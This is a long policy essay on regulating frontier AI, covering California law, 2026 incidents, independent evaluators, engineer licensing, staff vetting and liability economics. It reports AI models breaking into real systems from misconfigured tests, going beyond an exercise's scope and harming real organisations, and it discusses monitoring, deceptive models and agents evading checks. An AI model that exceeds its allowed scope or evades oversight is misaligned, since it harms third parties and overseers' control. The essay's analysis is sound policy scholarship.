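According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), the idea behind SB 53 is that the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices, since they have most of the expertise, and government bodies then verify what the companies claim. So far, California has done more to let companies design their practices than to verify their claims. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) notes that a newer law, SB 813, creates state-approved auditors but leaves their use voluntary. Another, AB 1405, will require AI auditors to register from 2029 but doesn't require any developer to hire one.

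### The 2026 test incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed break-ins by their models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case, from January, to the three Anthropic had already reported. One outside partner had built the tests in all four cases. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet.

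Anthropic found the first three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed some tests that also had internet access, and the company found the fourth case only in August, while gathering transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious. So a company that was looking for such incidents still missed one for about seven months. Reporting deadlines don't help much with missed incidents, because they start only when the company discovers the incident or has reason to believe it happened.

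The UK AI Security Institute, a government tester, also had trouble when it deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise on a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The first explanation supports Ball and Ramakrishnan, since no compute threshold would have caught a badly configured test. But a rule targeting capabilities would be designed to detect the faults in the models. Because an outside partner ran the faulty tests, a law on developers would also have to make them responsible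 for their contractors.

Companies probably would not have to report such incidents under SB 53, even though the act covers models that a developer uses only internally. Its definition of a "critical safety incident" mostly requires death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The definition also includes a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An agent that breaks into a company's database and injures nobody would probably not meet the definition.

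In Europe, the dispute is over whether the AI Act's research exemption covers these incidents or they count as a failure to assess risks arising from development. The argument for the exemption looks strongest in Anthropic's January case, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and weaker for any model that customers were already using. An entity-based law could avoid much of this dispute because its duties would apply to the company whether or not a model had reached the market.

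### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders have also started to check what companies say about their own risks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues through a chain of eight claims that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, that is, by pursuing aims their developer did not intend. Some of the claims are about the models, for example that they probably have no strong hidden abilities, and others are about the company, for example that its monitoring would probably catch harmful behaviour.

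METR's review followed in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk had been low as of July. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly light, since METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but did neither.

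Anthropic has since given METR better terms. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team has access much like an employee's and will publish its own risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team has six members, who work with company equipment and internal tools. Anthropic can't veto what the team publishes, but it can require the team to redact certain sensitive information. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced a similar arrangement with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

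The right to redact can keep important evidence from the public. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators saw extensive private data on how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic let them publish their main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Readers have to take much of this on trust, because the deeper access that gave METR better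 evidence also gave it more evidence that Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with staff from some of those companies. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. The objection about authority seems the most serious, because it would apply to even the most independent evaluator who was there only at the company's invitation.

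California may turn some of this into law. Recommendations announced in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) would have the state set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The state could also order a company to shut down a model in an emergency, and could limit the use of AI to design its own successors. Those last two powers target models, so the result would be another hybrid. As Moses points out, California bills usually take effect the January after they pass, so an ordinary bill passed in 2027 would apply from 2028.

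## The case for licensing engineers and vetting staff

A company that has to publish a safety framework can still hire anyone it likes to carry it out. Professional licensing, which is mostly a response to careless engineers, would require people to show competence and accept binding standards before building commercial AI products. Personnel vetting would limit who may work on frontier models or learn how they work, mostly to guard against disloyal engineers.

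### A licence to build AI

Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, makes the fullest case for licensing in *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025). She blames harmful AI on engineers who don't know how to build better systems, or whose employers tell them not to. Her main example is the rush to build medical AI during the COVID-19 pandemic. Developers produced hundreds of tools within months, some in under four weeks. One review examined 62 that diagnosed patients or predicted the course of the disease from chest scans, and found none fit for clinical use. Some of the failures came from basic errors in training and testing. Sharma also objects to selling unfinished products to desperate hospitals. Under her proposal, an engineer could lose the right to practise for either the errors or the sales.

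The process would start with education. Many universities already teach similar AI courses, but few require students to take any on safety, security or ethics. Graduates would then have to satisfy a federal licensing board, which would include engineers and members of the public. The board would decide what counts as AI engineering. Sharma thinks training a model must count, but leaves open whether collecting the data or testing the model should. The board could create different grades of licence for different work.

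Licensed engineers would have to follow detailed technical and ethical standards. Sharma would model these on the psychiatric profession's diagnostic manual, which thousands of experts spent six years drafting, testing in the field and opening to public comment. She finds existing AI standards thin by comparison. Writing such a manual for AI could also be slow. One finished today after six years' work would have been started about two years before ChatGPT was released.

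Colleagues and members of the public could report an engineer who broke the standards. A tribunal would investigate, hold a hearing and impose anything from extra training to the loss of the licence. The engineer could appeal. Injured people could also sue for malpractice. The scheme would therefore help prevent harm, by keeping incompetent people out, as well as deal with it afterwards.

### Refusing an employer

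Sharma's most distinctive claim is that a licence would give engineers power over their employers. A hospital can't order a doctor to see twice as many patients if that would mean giving them substandard care. Similarly, if the profession decided that nobody should publish the weights of highly capable models, Meta could not make its engineers publish them. Employers would probably pay for their engineers' malpractice insurance, as hospitals do for doctors, which would give managers a financial reason not to ask engineers to break the profession's rules. An engineer who resigned would keep the licence and could show it to investors or a new employer.

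The standard would bind every licensed engineer, so a company could fire one who refused to violate it, but could not legally hire a licensed replacement to do the same work. California's SB 53 protects some employees who report a catastrophic danger, but it doesn't give them a professional duty to refuse to create one.

However, this works only where the profession has clearly forbidden something. Sharma accepts that responsible engineers will disagree at the cutting edge, and wants malpractice law to protect minority views that have respectable support. That would protect an engineer who thinks a release is safe as well as one who thinks it is reckless, so the employer could give the job to the engineer who thinks it is safe.

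### Why courts have rejected software malpractice

In an ordinary negligence case, a jury asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and it may find a whole industry's habits unreasonable. Malpractice law uses customary care instead. *AI Malpractice* (Choi, 2024) explains that the jury asks only whether the professional departed from the customary practices of the field, usually based on evidence from other professionals. This standard can be stricter or more lenient than reasonable care, depending on the custom.

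US courts have almost always refused to apply malpractice law to software. In *Hospital Computer Systems v. Staten Island Hospital* (1992), a hospital was paying more than $20,000 a month for a custom billing system that never worked properly. The hospital switched to another system, and the supplier sued. The judge let part of the hospital's breach-of-warranty claim continue but rejected its tort counterclaims. He reasoned that clients place special trust in professionals because their profession and state licensing rules hold them to higher standards, and that programmers had no such obligations.

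A federal court in Minnesota followed the same reasoning in *Superior Edge v. Monsanto* (2014). Monsanto had hired a firm to write software that its sales staff could use at farmers' kitchen tables, and argued that work this technical should be held to a professional standard. The court dismissed the malpractice claim, holding that the work's complexity was irrelevant because earlier courts had relied on the lack of licensing and professional regulation.

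*Software Malpractice in the Age of AI* (Tobey, 2018) describes a few exceptions, the most important of which is *Diversified Graphics v. Groves* (1989), where a federal appeals court held computer consultants to a professional standard. The Minnesota court distinguished that case because the consultants worked for an accounting firm. Tobey thinks the distinction will weaken as software takes over the work of doctors, lawyers and accountants. If a program makes the diagnosis, courts may treat the programmer as the nearest responsible human.

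These cases support Sharma's view that courts won't treat engineers as professionals until they have licences. But Choi considers licensing neither necessary nor sufficient, and points out that courts developed malpractice law when training and ethics in medicine and law were still unsettled. Choi seems right about why the doctrine exists, but Sharma's view looks like a safer prediction of how judges will rule, since several courts have given the missing licence as their reason.

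A licence might still attract few takers unless the law required one. Tobey saw the licensing exam for software engineers that Texas announced in 2012 as a sign of a maturing profession. But NCEES, the body that runs US engineering exams, announced in 2018 that it would drop the exam, after only 81 people had taken it across five sittings.

Even members of a recognised profession would not owe a duty to everyone. Sharma expects malpractice law to protect third parties, but Musser (2025), in *Software Torts and Software Contracts*, notes that they can sue a professional for purely financial loss only if they belong to a limited group that the work was meant to benefit and relied on the work. A shop that lost a week's sales because of another company's AI agent would probably have no malpractice claim. The limit matters less for deaths and injuries, because people have a general duty to take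 reasonable care when their conduct risks physical harm.

### Are there customs to judge anyone by?

Choi would treat an occupation as a profession if its practitioners must rely on judgement because the science is uncertain, if even good practitioners cannot avoid bad outcomes, and if society needs the service anyway. If society does not need the service, he sees no reason to exempt people who create a risk from the usual responsibility for it.

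He thinks AI developers only partly meet the first condition. They choose a network's structure and settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each round of training changes the weights. Nobody can predict exactly which values will work best, so developers rely on trial and error. But the range of sensible choices is fairly narrow, software can increasingly search it, and much of the work on training data is routine. If experts come to agree on how to do the rest, juries could apply the ordinary standard of reasonable care and would not need the special one.

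Choi accepts that AI will cause some unavoidable harm, but in 2024 he doubted that society depended on AI. He compared it to early aviation, which the American Law Institute's 1938 summary of tort law classed as "ultrahazardous" because planes were hard to control, could do serious damage and were not yet common or essential. Courts made operators pay for crashes however careful they had been. Choi recommends the same strict liability for AI for now, and a review in the legal scholarship journal Jotwell supports his recommendation. AI is much more widely used today, so his third condition, that society depends on the service, is closer to being met, although a service can be common without being essential.

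Sharma replies that a young field needs a profession to develop the standards it lacks. This is a fair answer about licensing, since a board could set minimum standards before everything is settled, but it is less convincing about malpractice. Only a few companies train frontier models, so the custom of the field would largely be whatever those companies already do. If all of them tested dangerous models in badly isolated systems, an engineer who did the same could defend himself by pointing to the others. Musser thinks juries could override a custom in exceptional cases, but they would do so only after someone had been hurt.

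### Restricting who may work on frontier AI

A competent engineer can still steal a model's weights. Supporters of vetting point to cases like Linwei Ding's. In January 2026, a federal jury convicted Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. According to prosecutors, he joined Google in 2019 and began copying confidential files about its AI chips and data centres in 2022. The case shows that insiders are a threat to AI companies, but it also suggests that a check at hiring isn't enough, because the copying began about three years after he was hired.

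Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed much stricter rules in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects foreign governments to try to steal the most important AI secrets, and wants researchers to have security clearances, work under constant monitoring, share information only with those who need it and accept limits on their freedom to leave. The case for this is strongest if a few people know something that would let a rival state catch up quickly, because export controls on chips would not stop one of them from passing it on in conversation.

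Nationality rules are cheaper to administer. The "deemed export" rule on sharing controlled technology, for example, depends on the employee's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. The best argument for such a rule is that a foreign government can threaten an employee's relatives or prosecute the employee on a visit home, even if the employee is loyal to the company. But nationality is a crude measure of that danger. Permanent residents of the United States are exempt, so the rule can treat two engineers from the same town differently even when their families are equally exposed to pressure. The rule also does nothing about U.S. citizens who sell secrets for money.

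In March 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. Officials feared that they might reveal confidential information or that the US might detain them. Anyone who went anyway had to tell officials in advance and brief them afterwards. *The Information* reported the same month that the parent company of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, was holding some employees' passports. Such limits could make it harder for foreign companies to recruit staff or question them about their work. Their legitimacy is weak, though, because informal instructions give researchers no clear decision to appeal against, and the limits burden people who are not suspected of anything.

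A government could also classify the research itself. US law has classified information about nuclear weapon design since 1946, wherever it originates. Unlike compute thresholds and chip controls, classification would cover an algorithmic secret that doesn't show up in a model's test scores. But outside researchers could no longer check the work or use it to improve safety, and METR's experience with redacted evidence at Anthropic shows how much even milder secrecy can hide. Classification might also violate the constitutional protection of speech.

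### Firms and teams make the decisions

Critics of licensing say that no single engineer decides how to build a frontier model. Executives set the deadline, one team collects the data, another trains the model and a third tests it. Musser points out that malpractice liability usually falls on individuals, which suits software poorly because most developers are salaried employees of large companies.

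Sharma draws on structural engineering. In 1981, walkways at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City collapsed and killed 114 people. An engineer had approved an unsafe design change orally, without a proper review, assuming a colleague would catch any mistake. The engineer argued that each engineer was responsible only for his own part. The professional body disagreed, and held that the engineer who seals a design is responsible for all of it. An AI profession could likewise make one licensed person responsible for everything from the training data to the final safety tests.

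Requiring an engineer's signature would help with failures like the badly configured tests at Anthropic's outside partner, since somebody would have had to confirm that the test systems were cut off from the internet. It would work less well for a model as a whole. Nobody can calculate whether a frontier model will behave well the way a structural engineer can calculate whether a walkway will hold, so the signature might only identify whom to blame. Companies might also give the job to someone too junior to resist pressure to sign, so they would need duties of their own, such as giving the signatory enough time and the power to stop a release.

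The objection is weaker against vetting, because a single insider can copy a file. But background checks don't stop executives from openly releasing a model too early.

### Developers outside the system

Sharma would require licences only for people who build commercial products. She excludes academic research and open-source work because, she argues, doctors who study new treatments in a laboratory are not practising medicine. This protects students and hobbyists, but it also leaves a large gap, because a research group could train a powerful model and publish the weights without ever selling anything. The comparison with medicine fails here, since anyone could download the model and patients can't get an experimental operation that way.

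A licensing board could accommodate self-taught engineers by letting anyone sit the exam, with or without a degree, although Sharma emphasises accredited education. Foreign developers are a harder problem. An American licence would not bind a team in Beijing, and an American nationality rule might send talented people to work there. Supporters would probably reply that a country can still protect the systems its own companies build, and can require a licensed engineer to approve any foreign product before it goes on sale there. Neither measure would stop people from downloading an open-weight model.

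There are also many more people than companies to supervise. Choi cites a 2019 estimate of as few as 22,000 highly trained AI specialists worldwide, or up to 300,000 including researchers and practitioners in wider technical teams. A regulator could license fewer people by covering only those who approve training runs or have access to model weights, which would come close to regulating the companies.

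### Professions that protect themselves

Professionals who control entry to their field can keep out competitors and raise their own pay. Nearly a third of American workers need a licence, including hair braiders in some states. Cosmetologists need, on average, ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. Professional bodies may also set low standards or fail to enforce them. Sharma acknowledges these problems and mentions complaints that medical discipline is too slow, secretive and lenient.

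She would give non-practising members as many seats on the board as practising engineers, fund the board properly and open its disciplinary process to the public. A separate agency, such as the Federal Trade Commission, could enforce the standards, and antitrust law could stop the board from shutting out competitors. These safeguards are sensible, but in AI the people who know enough to write the exam mostly work for, or hope to work for, the companies whose products the profession would judge. Excluding them would leave the board without expertise, but if it relied on them, it might adopt their employers' habits as its standards.

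Governments could abuse vetting, because officials who can refuse a clearance without giving reasons can exclude critics as well as spies. A fair system would tell rejected engineers the main reasons and let them appeal to someone independent, even if some of the evidence remained secret.

### When AI writes the code

All of these proposals assume that people build AI, but AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% at writing the code that serves models. Google DeepMind reported in October that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute,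 according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*.

A licensing board could treat an agent like an unlicensed assistant and make the engineer who approves its work responsible for it. Judging by DeepMind's figure, most changes still have a person who could take that responsibility. But a person can steer an agent without checking what it wrote, and an engineer's licence provides little assurance about thousands of lines she approved without reading. The licensing exam would have to test whether she can supervise agents, for example by limiting the agents' permissions and designing checks they can't easily evade. The standards would have to specify which changes a person must read.

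It would be difficult to judge an engineer's supervision of AI systems by customary practice. OpenAI's success rate on a set of research tasks doubled in seven months, so a level of supervision that was normal in March might have been wasteful or dangerously lax by October. The safest rule would probably be to require human approval for a short list of decisions, such as starting a large training run, changing the monitoring or releasing a model.

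Vetting has a similar problem. An AI agent with access to the weights has no nationality, and a background check can't establish whether it is trustworthy. The company has to test the model and monitor what it does, so a rule about trusted staff becomes a rule about models. Classification would also become harder. If an agent can explain how to train a frontier model, keeping the research papers secret won't protect that knowledge from people allowed to use the agent.

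## The case for liability, and whether lawsuits change conduct

Compute thresholds, safety frameworks and licensing exams all require somebody to decide in advance what a careful developer should do. Under liability, the developer chooses its own precautions, and a court makes it pay for harm after it happens. A company that expects to pay has a reason to look for whatever prevents the most harm for the money, whether that means isolating its test systems, delaying a release or hiring more security staff. Leaving this choice to developers is attractive in AI because sensible precautions change every few months, and most of the people who understand them work for developers.

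### What a claimant has to prove

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a badly isolated test and shuts down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. To win a negligence case, the patient's family would have to prove that the developer owed the patient a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused the death. US judges sometimes use Judge Learned Hand's 1947 test, under which a defendant should have taken a precaution if it would have cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented. Under strict liability, the family would have to prove only that the agent caused the death, however careful the developer had been. In a malpractice case, the family would have to prove that the developer departed from its profession's customary practice.

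Product liability is somewhere between negligence and strict liability. The claimant has to prove that the product was defective, and in design cases US courts often ask whether a safer design was reasonably available. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother bring such a claim against Character.AI, whose chatbot her 14-year-old son had used heavily before he killed himself. The judge treated the app as a product so far as the claim concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed.

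Fault and causation are hard to prove when most of the evidence is on the developer's servers. The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused a system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect agreement on it. The EU still has a revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software and applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. Claimants don't have to prove fault, and a court can presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove one. But only individuals can claim, and not for purely financial loss, so the patient's family could use the directive but the hospital could not.

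### Shavell's four conditions

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, gave four considerations for choosing between lawsuits and rules. A journal published the paper in 1984.

The first is who knows more about the risk. If companies know more than officials, liability has the advantage, because it lets the better-informed party choose the precautions. Developers do know their own models better than a regulator with a few dozen staff. But METR's review of Anthropic's risk report suggested that developers don't understand the worst risks well either, and a company can't weigh a precaution against a risk it can't estimate.

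The second is whether the company could pay for the harm, which is a serious problem for AI.

The third is whether it might escape being sued. Localio and colleagues (1991), in *Relation between Malpractice Claims and Adverse Events Due to Negligence*, estimated that fewer than 2% of patients injured by negligence in New York hospitals filed a claim. Chatbot transcripts make some harms easier to trace than a surgeon's mistake. But a terrorist might get help from several models, or from an open-weight model whose safeguards someone else had removed. And if an AI system causes ten million people to lose $20 each, few will hire a lawyer.

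The last consideration is administrative cost. A regulator costs money even if nobody gets hurt, while courts are needed only when somebody sues. This usually favours liability, but less so in frontier AI, where there are few firms to supervise and a single trial could require years of expert evidence.

These conditions favour liability for harms like bad medical advice, which can be traced to a company that can pay for them, and regulation for a model that could help someone start a pandemic. Most systems will pose both kinds of risk. Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), found that either tool could work better than the other, since regulators lack knowledge and companies may avoid paying, but that using both is generally best.

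### A developer that cannot pay

Suppose a developer worth $20 billion has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer can't lose more than it has, so it risks an expected loss of only $200 million. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed this situation mathematically. Let *x* be the cost of care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident given that care, *L* the harm and *y* the company's assets. Society would like the company to minimise

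x + p(x) × L

but under strict liability, a company that cares only about its average result will minimise

x + p(x) × y

If *y* is smaller than *L*, the company takes too little care, and if *y* is small enough, it takes none.

Shavell also showed that the problem is less severe under negligence. Suppose a $180 million safety programme would cut the developer's chance of disaster from 1% to 0.2%, and a court would consider buying it reasonable care.

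| Expected cost | Without the programme | With the programme |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To society | $1 billion | $380 million |
| To the developer, strict liability | $200 million | $220 million |
| To the developer, negligence | $200 million | $180 million |

Under strict liability, a developer that bought the programme would still face a 0.2% chance of losing its $20 billion. The programme would save the developer only $160 million, less than its cost, so the developer would not buy it. Under negligence, a developer that bought the programme would owe nothing after an accident, so it would save the full $200 million. If the programme cost $250 million, the developer would refuse it under either rule, even though society would gain enormously.

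This is a problem for Choi, who recommends strict liability for AI for now. But negligence has drawbacks too. Under it, a developer that bought the programme would ignore the remaining 0.2% risk, which is worth another $200 million in expected harm, and might build a system that society would be better off without. The argument also depends on whether a court can determine what reasonable care was. Strict liability looks better for harms that a developer can afford to pay for, but negligence may do more to prevent some of the harms that are too large for it to cover.

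The largest developers are worth much more than $20 billion. A share sale in October 2025 valued OpenAI at $500 billion. But most of a valuation like that reflects hopes of future profit, and much of it would disappear if the company caused a catastrophe.

### Insurance, near misses and the nuclear scheme

The $20 billion developer would have little reason to insure itself fully. A fair premium for $100 billion of cover would be $1 billion, and four-fifths of that would pay for losses the developer would never bear. A government could make insurance compulsory. If insurers could see whether the developer had adopted the safety programme, they could lower the premium to $200 million if it had, and the developer would spend $180 million on the programme to save $800 million. But if insurers can't observe care, Shavell found that compulsory insurance weakens the incentive to take it, because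 the developer pays the same premium whatever it does and no longer has its own $20 billion at stake.

An insurer can easily check whether a factory has sprinklers, but it would find it much harder to judge whether a laboratory's monitoring would catch a deceptive model. Evaluators working inside the company could help. Insurers can also pay only a limited amount. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) uses about $20 billion as a loss that insurers could feasibly cover all or most of, which would leave $80 billion of the harm in this example uncovered.

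Governments could instead extend liability to a developer's parent company or major shareholders. Shavell thinks this would reduce risk if those owners have assets at stake and can control the developer's conduct. He is more doubtful about requiring developers to hold a minimum level of assets, because that would exclude firms able to pay for the expected harm but not for the actual harm if it occurred.

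Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed in 2024 that courts award punitive damages for near misses. Suppose a type of failure has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion in harm, which nobody could pay, and a 10% chance of causing a minor accident. The expected harm from the catastrophe is $1 billion a year. If a court charged the developer $10 billion in punitive damages after each minor accident, the developer would expect to pay the same $1 billion a year on average, before any catastrophe and while it was still solvent.

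Weil's proposal would require juries to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that didn't happen, which would be difficult. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) objects that the awards would send developers a noisy signal and might violate the constitutional right to due process. The second objection is serious because the US Supreme Court held in 2003 that few punitive awards above nine times the compensation would be constitutional. If the minor accident caused $10 million in damage, Weil's award would be 1,000 times that. The paper favors having the government act as insurer of last resort and charge developers according to their risk. This would lead to less litigation, but someone would still have to estimate the risk, and no government could compensate for human extinction.

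The United States already has a special liability scheme for nuclear accidents. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the operator of a large reactor must carry $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country pays up to about $166 million per reactor, in instalments. With roughly 95 reactors, about $16 billion is available. The act caps liability at that point, and Congress would have to decide on any further compensation.

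*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes something similar for "Critical AI Occurrences". The developer would be strictly liable up to a cap, would have to carry insurance, and would be the only party that victims could sue. Bankruptcy already limits what a developer can pay, so victims would get more than they would now if the cap were well above the developer's assets and insurance covered the difference.

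Sharing the cost would be harder in AI because the industry has so few firms. To raise $16 billion, five to ten developers would each have to contribute $1.6 billion to $3.2 billion, which would give them a strong reason to watch each other's safety practices. But $16 billion may be far too little. Japan's government has put the total cost of the Fukushima accident, including decommissioning, at more than 20 trillion yen, or well over $100 billion. Price-Anderson also can't be used to show that liability makes reactors safe, because US reactors are strictly regulated for safety too.

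### Do malpractice suits make doctors more careful?

Researchers have studied deterrence extensively in medicine. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020), a review in the medical journal *JAMA*, covers 37 studies that compared the quality of care under different levels of liability risk. Many used changes in state law, such as caps on damages, to make the comparison.

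Of 20 studies of deaths outside obstetrics, 15 found no association with liability risk and five found limited evidence of one. Of 16 studies of childbirth, nine found no association and seven found limited evidence of one. None of the seven studies of readmissions and avoidable hospital stays found an association. The review concluded that greater liability, at least in its current form, was not associated with better care.

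Most of these studies compare more liability with less, so they can't show what would happen without any. In *Defensive Medicine*, Frakes and Gruber (2019) studied care without liability in the US military health system. Active-duty patients treated at military hospitals could not sue for negligence, while their family members at the same hospitals could, as could any patient treated at a civilian hospital. Patients who chose a military hospital might have differed from those who didn't, so the researchers also used the closure of base hospitals, which pushed patients into civilian care. They found suggestive evidence that immunity reduced spending on inpatient care by 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. Some of the care that doctors provide because they fear lawsuits therefore seems not to benefit patients.

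This evidence is fairly discouraging for anyone who expects lawsuits to make AI safe, but the test is imperfect. Patients who can sue over care at a military hospital sue the government, not the doctor, so their right to sue may do little to change the doctor's own incentives. Civilian doctors usually have insurance that pays for their mistakes, often at a premium that barely depends on their record. An AI developer that has to pay a large judgment itself, after a public trial, may react more strongly.

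Lawsuits can also reveal how accidents happen. In the 1980s, the American Society of Anesthesiologists began studying insurers' files on past claims and found that many of the worst injuries involved patients' breathing. The profession adopted better monitoring, and anaesthesia became much safer, although new equipment and training also contributed.

### The suits against OpenAI

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first US state to sue OpenAI. It alleged product liability, negligence and deceptive trade practices (Bloomberg Law, *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns*, 2026). It also sued OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally, which no state had done before (Small, *Florida Is Suing Sam Altman and OpenAI Over Public Safety Risks*, 2026). In September, a federal judge sent the case back to state court (Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back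 to state court*, 2026). Later that month, Florida asked for an order to halt the development of OpenAI's models (Walker and Lotz, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*, 2026). A lawsuit against a developer could therefore lead to a control on its technology.

Eight more states sued OpenAI in October under their consumer protection laws. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) describes allegations that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to kill themselves or others. The states also accuse OpenAI of misleading the public about its safety testing and of creating agents that hacked other companies. OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children and is reviewing misaligned models. The coverage mentions no executive as a defendant in these eight suits.

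*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) also reports dozens of private suits. Some name executives. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in 2025, sued Altman as well as OpenAI, and the mother in the Character.AI case sued the company's two founders before that case settled. Personal liability could partly make up for a company's limited assets, because an executive would still have something to lose after the company went bankrupt. But companies often insure their executives and pay their legal costs, which weakens the effect.

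A state suing under consumer protection law avoids some of the problems private claimants face. It can seek penalties for deception without proving that the company caused a particular death, and it can act for people who would never sue. But a deception claim concerns what the company told the public, so a developer could reduce its exposure by making fewer promises about safety, without making its models any safer.

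There are signs that the suits have affected OpenAI's conduct. It announced parental controls about a week after the Raine family sued in August 2025, and introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026, two months after Florida sued. But the company also faced press coverage and political pressure, so it is hard to know how much the lawsuits mattered. Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, found that some of the new protections don't work as intended.

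Liability payments can be large enough to matter. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram to settle claims by nearly every state. That is 18,000 times the maximum fine for one violation of California's SB 53. But these cases concern harm that users had already suffered, and many had an identifiable victim and available chat logs, so they are much weaker evidence that liability would prevent a first catastrophe.

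### A shield for certified developers

Some people want to use protection from lawsuits as a reward. Dean Ball, who also co-wrote the main case for entity-based regulation, proposes a plan for this in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The government would authorise private bodies to certify AI developers. A developer could choose to join one of these bodies and show that it met a heightened standard of care. In return, people could not bring tort claims against it for harm that customers caused by misusing its models. A developer that did not join could still be sued in the ordinary way.

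Ball doubts that a central regulator could adapt fast enough, so he wants several bodies to compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking. Developers might choose the most lenient body, but his proposal includes safeguards against this, and the government would oversee the bodies.

The shield might block a suit by a widow who alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband. OpenAI is defending that case partly on free-speech grounds, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The shield would not block the October suits by the states, because Ball leaves consumer protection law in place. It also would not clearly cover an agent that hacked a company without any customer asking it to. Suicide cases would be harder to classify. OpenAI has argued that Adam Raine misused ChatGPT,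 and under Ball's proposal the outcome could depend largely on whether a court agreed.

The RISE Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would have offered protection on easier terms. To qualify, developers of AI tools for professionals such as doctors and lawyers would have had to publish technical documentation, but they would not have needed certification from an outside body.

The case for shielding certified developers from liability is stronger if liability deters little anyway. Victims would give up claims that a bankrupt developer might never have paid, and the public would get precautions that someone had checked. But a certifier can miss a danger that the developer knows about, and a fully protected developer would have less reason to fix it. A court could instead treat certification as evidence of reasonable care, which a claimant could rebut by showing that the developer knew of the danger and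 ignored it. Developers would then have less certainty, and perhaps fewer would seek certification, but those that did would still have some reason to fix the dangers they knew about.

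## Can a technical measure pick out the dangerous systems?

Certifiers, insurers and regulators need a way to tell which models deserve attention before anyone gets hurt. Rules on models depend on a measurement that can do this. A threshold can miss a dangerous model or catch a harmless one. Moving it usually reduces one error but increases the other, and reducing both requires a better measure.

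### Training compute

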